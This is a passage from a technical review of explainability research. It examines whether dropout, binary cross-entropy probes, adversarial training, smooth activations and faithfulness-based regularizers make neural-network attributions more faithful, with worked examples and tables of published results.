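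Researchers usually enlarge a middle layer's attribution map and lay it over the photograph, which assumes that each position in the layer depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. But deep convolutional units can depend on a much wider area, and in a language model, attention mixes information from other words into each position. Cheng and colleagues add that the units of a fully connected network do not correspond to any part of the input, so scores for them mean little to a reader.

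A more direct test would fit an additive surrogate to masked features at each depth and compare the random-mask R² across depths. A second test would carry the scores back to the input and measure how well they predict the effect of masking pixels or words. An explanation at a middle layer could do very well on the first test and badly on the second.

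## Whether training choices make attributions more faithful

Training with dropout could make explanations more faithful, because dropout weakens the joint effects of large groups of features (section 7). If those effects are weak, a network's output is close to a sum of the effects of single features and small groups, so an explanation made of such effects should describe that output more accurately.

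Evidence that dropout weakens interactions among large groups of features comes from proofs about fixed functions, from small networks trained on artificial data and, less directly, from image classifiers. If accuracy means random-mask R², we can calculate when weaker interactions make low-order explanations more accurate. In the Fourier form from section 2, the highest R² that an additive explanation can reach is the share of the variance from single features. That share rises only if interactions shrink proportionally more than main effects, so a training method that halved every effect would leave it unchanged.

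The conclusion therefore holds for random-mask R² but may not hold for other tests. For example, occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of masking one feature in any network, so dropout cannot improve its score on that test. The argument also applies much more to input dropout than to activation dropout, which has little effect on interactions that an earlier layer has already computed.

### The running example under dropout

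Suppose we apply input dropout at a rate of 0.5 to f = x1 + 2·x2·x3. The feature x1 survives half of the time, and x2 and x3 both survive a quarter of the time. Averaged over the dropout masks, the output is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2·x3. The table compares f with this average at the input where every feature is 1.

| | Original function | Averaged over dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output on the full input | 3 | 1 |
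| Gradient | (1, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| R² of the gradient | 0 | 0.43 |
| Coefficients of the best additive fit | (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| R² of the best additive fit | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The additive fit to the averaged function is off by 0.125 on every mask. When the gradient is used to predict the outputs on other masks from the full output, it is off by 0.5 on the two masks that hide both x2 and x3, and exact on the other six. Both explanations improve, but the gradient improves much more, so the gap between them narrows from 0.75 to 0.43. If trained networks behaved like this, dropout would make low-order explanations more faithful but also weaken the case for preferring them to gradients.

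This example illustrates averaging, and the averaged function is not a trained network. Whether training would produce that function depends on whether the software rescales the surviving values (section 7). If each feature is independently 1 or −1, the labels follow f exactly, and the network can choose only the sizes of the two terms, then it learns the averaged function with rescaling and the original f without it. Without rescaling, the additive fit stays at 0.75 whatever the dropout rate. Real networks have far more freedom, so neither calculation predicts what they will learn.

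The averaged function matters directly to anyone who leaves dropout on while explaining a network. Lengerich and colleagues point out that researchers have used dropout as an aid to interpretation even though it does not treat all effects equally. In the example, Shapley values computed with dropout on would make x1 twice as important as x2, while the network people use, with dropout off, gives the two features equal Shapley values.

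### When the rule involves many features

A more faithful explanation can come at the cost of a worse network. Suppose that the features are again 1 or −1 and that the correct output is

x1 + x2·x3·x4·x5.

For a network that has learned this rule perfectly, an additive explanation reaches an R² of at most 0.86 at the input where every feature is 1. With rescaled dropout at 0.5, the best sizes for the two terms are one half and one sixteenth. The additive R² then rises to 0.997 because the network has almost stopped using four of its five features. Its squared error on complete inputs rises from 0 to 56% of the variance in the labels.

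If the rule were only the product of the four features, dropout would shrink it to a sixteenth of its size but leave the additive R² at 0.27. In real data, the clearest sign of this problem is the bicycle-hire experiment in section 7, where the best dropout rate was zero.

### Experiments that vary dropout

Few researchers have varied dropout and then measured the faithfulness of attributions. In the closest test, *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network on three datasets of time series, such as sensor readings. They varied dropout, L1 and L2 weight penalties one at a time and scored nine attribution methods, including gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP.

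They used two removal tests. The first masks the highest-scoring time points wherever they fall, up to 20% of the input, and records the lowest predicted probability. The second masks a connected stretch around the highest-scoring point. They expected dropout to help on the first test and hurt on the second, because a network trained with dropout should rely less on any single feature.

A little dropout gave better results on the scattered test than either weight penalty on all three datasets, even where the networks were about equally accurate. On the connected test, the L2 penalty did better on two datasets. A dropout rate of 0.2 was markedly better than neighbouring settings across datasets. Heavier regularization tended to lower scores on the scattered test and raise them on the connected test. Löffler and colleagues call the influence of regularization "large but inconsistent".

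That is weak support for the argument from dropout. The researchers averaged over only two random starts and did not measure interactions, so a change in faithfulness could have another cause. In a related comparison on a different network, random maps scored 0.57 on the scattered test, high enough that the researchers doubted the test was entirely reliable. The scattered test also rewards a low probability after masking, so a network that is less confident overall will tend to do better on it, however good its attributions are.

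Differences in confidence generally make it harder to compare attributions across networks. Suppose one network's raw scores are exactly twice another's, and masking a feature removes all the evidence for a class. In the more confident network, the raw score falls from 4 to 0 and the probability from 0.98 to 0.50. In the other, the raw score falls from 2 to 0 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. A deletion test on probabilities gives the two networks different results, although they rank every feature identically.

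*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) introduces a test designed to avoid this. The test masks one image patch at a time, records the fall in the raw score, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution in each patch. Because only the ranking counts, a network can't do better just by being more or less confident. Every network is also fine-tuned on a set of images, half of which have one random patch masked, so that the masked test images resemble its training data. For ResNet-50, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%.

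Hesse and colleagues found that networks designed to be explainable had significantly more faithful attributions than standard ones. One of these, BagNet, adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so it is close to additive across distant patches. This fits the idea that networks with weaker interactions are easier to explain, although here the architecture limits the interactions, not training. They also confirmed, in a large comparison, that more accurate networks tend to have less faithful attributions. However, their test masks one patch at a time, and in the running example the gradient scores perfectly on such a test despite the interaction. The test would therefore not detect some of the improvement that dropout is supposed to bring.

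### How the final classifier is trained

Many image classifiers consist of a large pretrained network, called the backbone, and a small classifier on top, called a probe. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze the backbone and changed only how they trained the probe, which held less than 10% of the weights. This changed the attributions more than the choice of backbone training did.

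The probe is usually trained with cross-entropy, which converts the raw scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The researchers tested attributions on grids of photographs of different classes, as in section 4, and measured how much of the positive credit fell on the right photograph. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 backbones trained in four ways without the usual class labels. The first two columns use LRP on ordinary networks, and the last two use the built-in explanations of B-cos networks, whose units respond strongly only when the input closely matches their weights.

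| Backbone training | LRP, cross-entropy | LRP, binary | B-cos, cross-entropy | B-cos, binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | | |

Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks. For vision transformers, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the method and the backbone, while accuracy changed by about one point or less.

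The reason is that cross-entropy does not change when the same amount is added to every class's raw score. Suppose one probe gives "sheep" a raw score of 2·horns and "dog" a raw score of 0, and a second probe adds 5·grass to both scores. The two probes give the same probabilities for every image, so their loss is the same. But an attribution for the raw score of "sheep" credits only the horns in the first probe and mostly the grass in the second. Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent probes and explained the same class with LRP. One placed 65.7% of its credit on the right photograph and the other 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy does change when the same amount is added to every raw score, because it turns each score into a separate yes-or-no probability.

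These gains are in localisation, which is different from faithfulness. The attributions for both sheep probes accurately describe the raw score they explain. But the second doesn't explain well why the network chose "sheep" over "dog", which is probably what a user wants to know. Explaining the difference between the "sheep" and "dog" raw scores would give 2 to the horns and 0 to the grass for both probes, without any retraining. Binary cross-entropy improves how well the raw score matches the decision.

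Gairola and colleagues also ran a removal test, masking the lowest-scoring pixels first. Predictions were more stable for probes trained with binary cross-entropy, for most backbones and attribution methods. This is closer to evidence of faithfulness, but the two kinds of probe may differ in confidence, which can affect removal tests, as described above.

Replacing a single linear layer with a three-layer B-cos probe raised localisation for Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89% on DINO and from 69% to 83% on MoCo v2, and raised accuracy by 2.5 and 4.4 points respectively. Ordinary three-layer probes did worse than linear ones on the same grid test. The kind of layer therefore mattered more than the number of layers, although the argument from low-order effects might lead us to expect worse attributions from larger probes, which can combine the backbone's features in more complicated ways.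 This suggests that how a network combines features can matter as much as how many it combines, at least for localisation.

### Adversarial training and BlockMNIST

Several researchers had noticed that adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked inputs correctly (section 7), produces cleaner gradient maps. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether these maps also highlight the pixels that carry information about the class more accurately.

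Their measure, DiffROAR, adapts the remove-and-retrain test from section 3. They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient, then train one new network on images that keep only the top k% and another on images that keep only the bottom k%. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. Random rankings score 0 on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

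The evaluation covered four image datasets. Gradients from ordinary networks sometimes did well, as on photographs of house numbers, where the score was positive for every k below 100%, but they could fail badly on other datasets. Gradients from adversarially trained networks did well consistently.

DiffROAR has the weaknesses of retraining, so the researchers also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they know which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals that is the same for every class. Gradients from ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those from adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

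Shah and colleagues call the error feature leakage, because the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. For example, suppose a network computes the evidence for a digit in each block and adds the two values, so that f = top + bottom. The derivative is 1 for both blocks wherever the digit is, although the block without the digit contributes nothing. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset for ordinary networks with one very wide hidden layer.

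Whether the leaking gradient is unfaithful depends on the question it is used to answer. It correctly shows that the network would respond if something digit-like appeared in the other block, but it is a bad guide to what produced this particular output. In the illustration, multiplying the gradient by the input would correct this. Adversarial training seems to bring the answers to the two questions into agreement by producing a network that responds less to small changes in the irrelevant block. This helps people who read gradients as a record of what the network used.

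More recent evidence from removal tests is less impressive. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added step that blurs the feature maps of an early layer. They ran the ROAD test from section 3, where higher scores are better, on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

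| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, with blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | ROAD, gradient saliency | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ROAD, gradient saliency | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
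| ImageNette (photographs) | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | ROAD, gradient saliency | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| | ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training alone hardly changed the faithfulness of gradient saliency. For Integrated Gradients, faithfulness improved on two datasets and got slightly worse on the third. The networks lost 10 to 26 points of accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison between networks may also have the problem that Hesse and colleagues describe, since ROAD depends on how each network responds when pixels are removed.

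People's opinions of the maps changed much more. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from the first two datasets to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. Agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. On the same two datasets, the ROAD score for these maps moved by at most 0.04, and accuracy fell by about ten points. Training can therefore make explanations much more plausible, in the sense used in section 1, while making them little more faithful.

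### Smoother networks

Adversarial training makes a network respond more smoothly to its input, but one can also aim for smoothness directly. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, and thousands of such jumps give a network's gradient fine, irregular detail. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) replaces ReLU with a version blurred by a Gaussian, so that the slope rises gradually. At one setting, the slope is 0.17 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.83 at 1.

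Researchers measured the fineness of a gradient map by its expected frequency, the sum of the map's spatial frequencies, each weighted by its strength. Across four image datasets, with ten random starts each, networks with more blurring had lower expected frequencies and simpler gradient maps. The researchers also defined an explanation gap, the difference in expected frequency between the map for the original network and the map for a smoothed stand-in. SmoothGrad has this gap because averaging over noisy inputs amounts to explaining a blurred copy of the network. Training a smoother network gives a simpler map without using a stand-in.

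Under this definition, plain gradients have no gap in any network, and smoothing a map after training always risks making it less faithful. But faithfulness can also mean predicting the effect of removing a feature. On the rippled line in section 6, SmoothGrad did not match the derivative but correctly predicted the effect of removal. In a network trained without ripples, the plain gradient would match both the derivative and the removal effect, which is the best reason to expect smoother training to help. Simpler maps alone do not show that it helps, and a removal test on the smoothed networks would be more direct evidence.

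*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had earlier reached similar results for stability. Weight decay, replacing ReLU with the smooth function Softplus, and penalizing rapid changes in the gradient all made explanations steadier when the input changed slightly. Moderate weight decay also raised accuracy, while strong weight decay lowered it. Stability differs from faithfulness, but it is relevant to how informative a gradient can be. The theorems of Günther and colleagues in section 6 imply that a gradient is informative about other inputs only if it cannot change too quickly.

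### Rewarding faithfulness during training

A more direct approach is to put a faithfulness test into the loss. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) describes ID-ExpO, which trains a network so that its explanations score well on insertion and deletion. On CIFAR-10, it gave better insertion and deletion scores than the other training methods compared. It also improved sensitivity-n (section 3), which was not part of the loss.

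The sensitivity-n result is reassuring, because a network could otherwise improve a test score without becoming easier to explain. But sensitivity-n still masks features, so the network may have learned to react to masks in a way that improves its score. In section 1, faithfulness scores fell after training that rewarded maps for falling on the clothing, and rewarding a map for its location can pull it away from what the network uses. Training that rewards maps for predicting the network's behaviour has no such built-in conflict, but it favours the behaviour that the chosen test examines.

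### Attributions built into a language model

Madsen and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary training does not guarantee that any explanation is faithful. The training objective rewards correct predictions, but it does not require masked inputs to be meaningful, gradients to predict the effect of large changes, or the network's internal variables to match anything a person would recognise. They add that equally accurate networks can have different mechanisms and so give contradictory attributions for the same input.

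This claim is about guarantees, since the researchers accept that methods applied after training can succeed in principle. The nearly perfect results for gradients on disconnected photographs in section 4 show that they sometimes do, but a user usually cannot tell whether they have succeeded for a particular network.

Their alternative is to make attributions part of training. Steerling-8B, the language model introduced in section 1, has two kinds of built-in attribution that bear on the question here:

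- For input tokens, the score is the model's raw score for the output minus its raw score with that token masked. This is occlusion, on a model that has seen masked text from the start of training. Fine-tuning with masks, as in section 6, gives a weaker version of the same assurance.
- For concepts, the raw score is the sum of one contribution from each concept in a library of over 33,000, plus a remainder that the concepts do not explain. The sum is exact because the model computes its output this way.

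The first kind settles whether the test is valid, but it does not make the model additive. In the running example, occlusion would still count the joint contribution of x2 and x3 twice. Training on randomly masked text resembles input dropout, so by the argument at the start of this section, such a model should have weaker high-order interactions. Measuring its random-mask R² would be a good test of that argument at scale.

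The concept scores are additive only in the model's final step, like the scores for x1 + 2u in section 8, so they don't show how the words of a prompt combine to activate a concept. A concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A reader would misunderstand its contribution to the output even though the score was numerically exact. Madsen and colleagues therefore penalise the model during training when the variables drift from their labels and when it relies on the unexplained remainder.

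They trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute, and found that the module added a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. In a second comparison, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The first comparison is better evidence about lost performance, because models with more compute would be expected to do better anyway. But it isolates only the effect of the concept module, which makes up 4% of the model's weights. Attributions to input words depend on masked training, and the comparison doesn't show how much choosing that over ordinary next-word prediction reduces performance.
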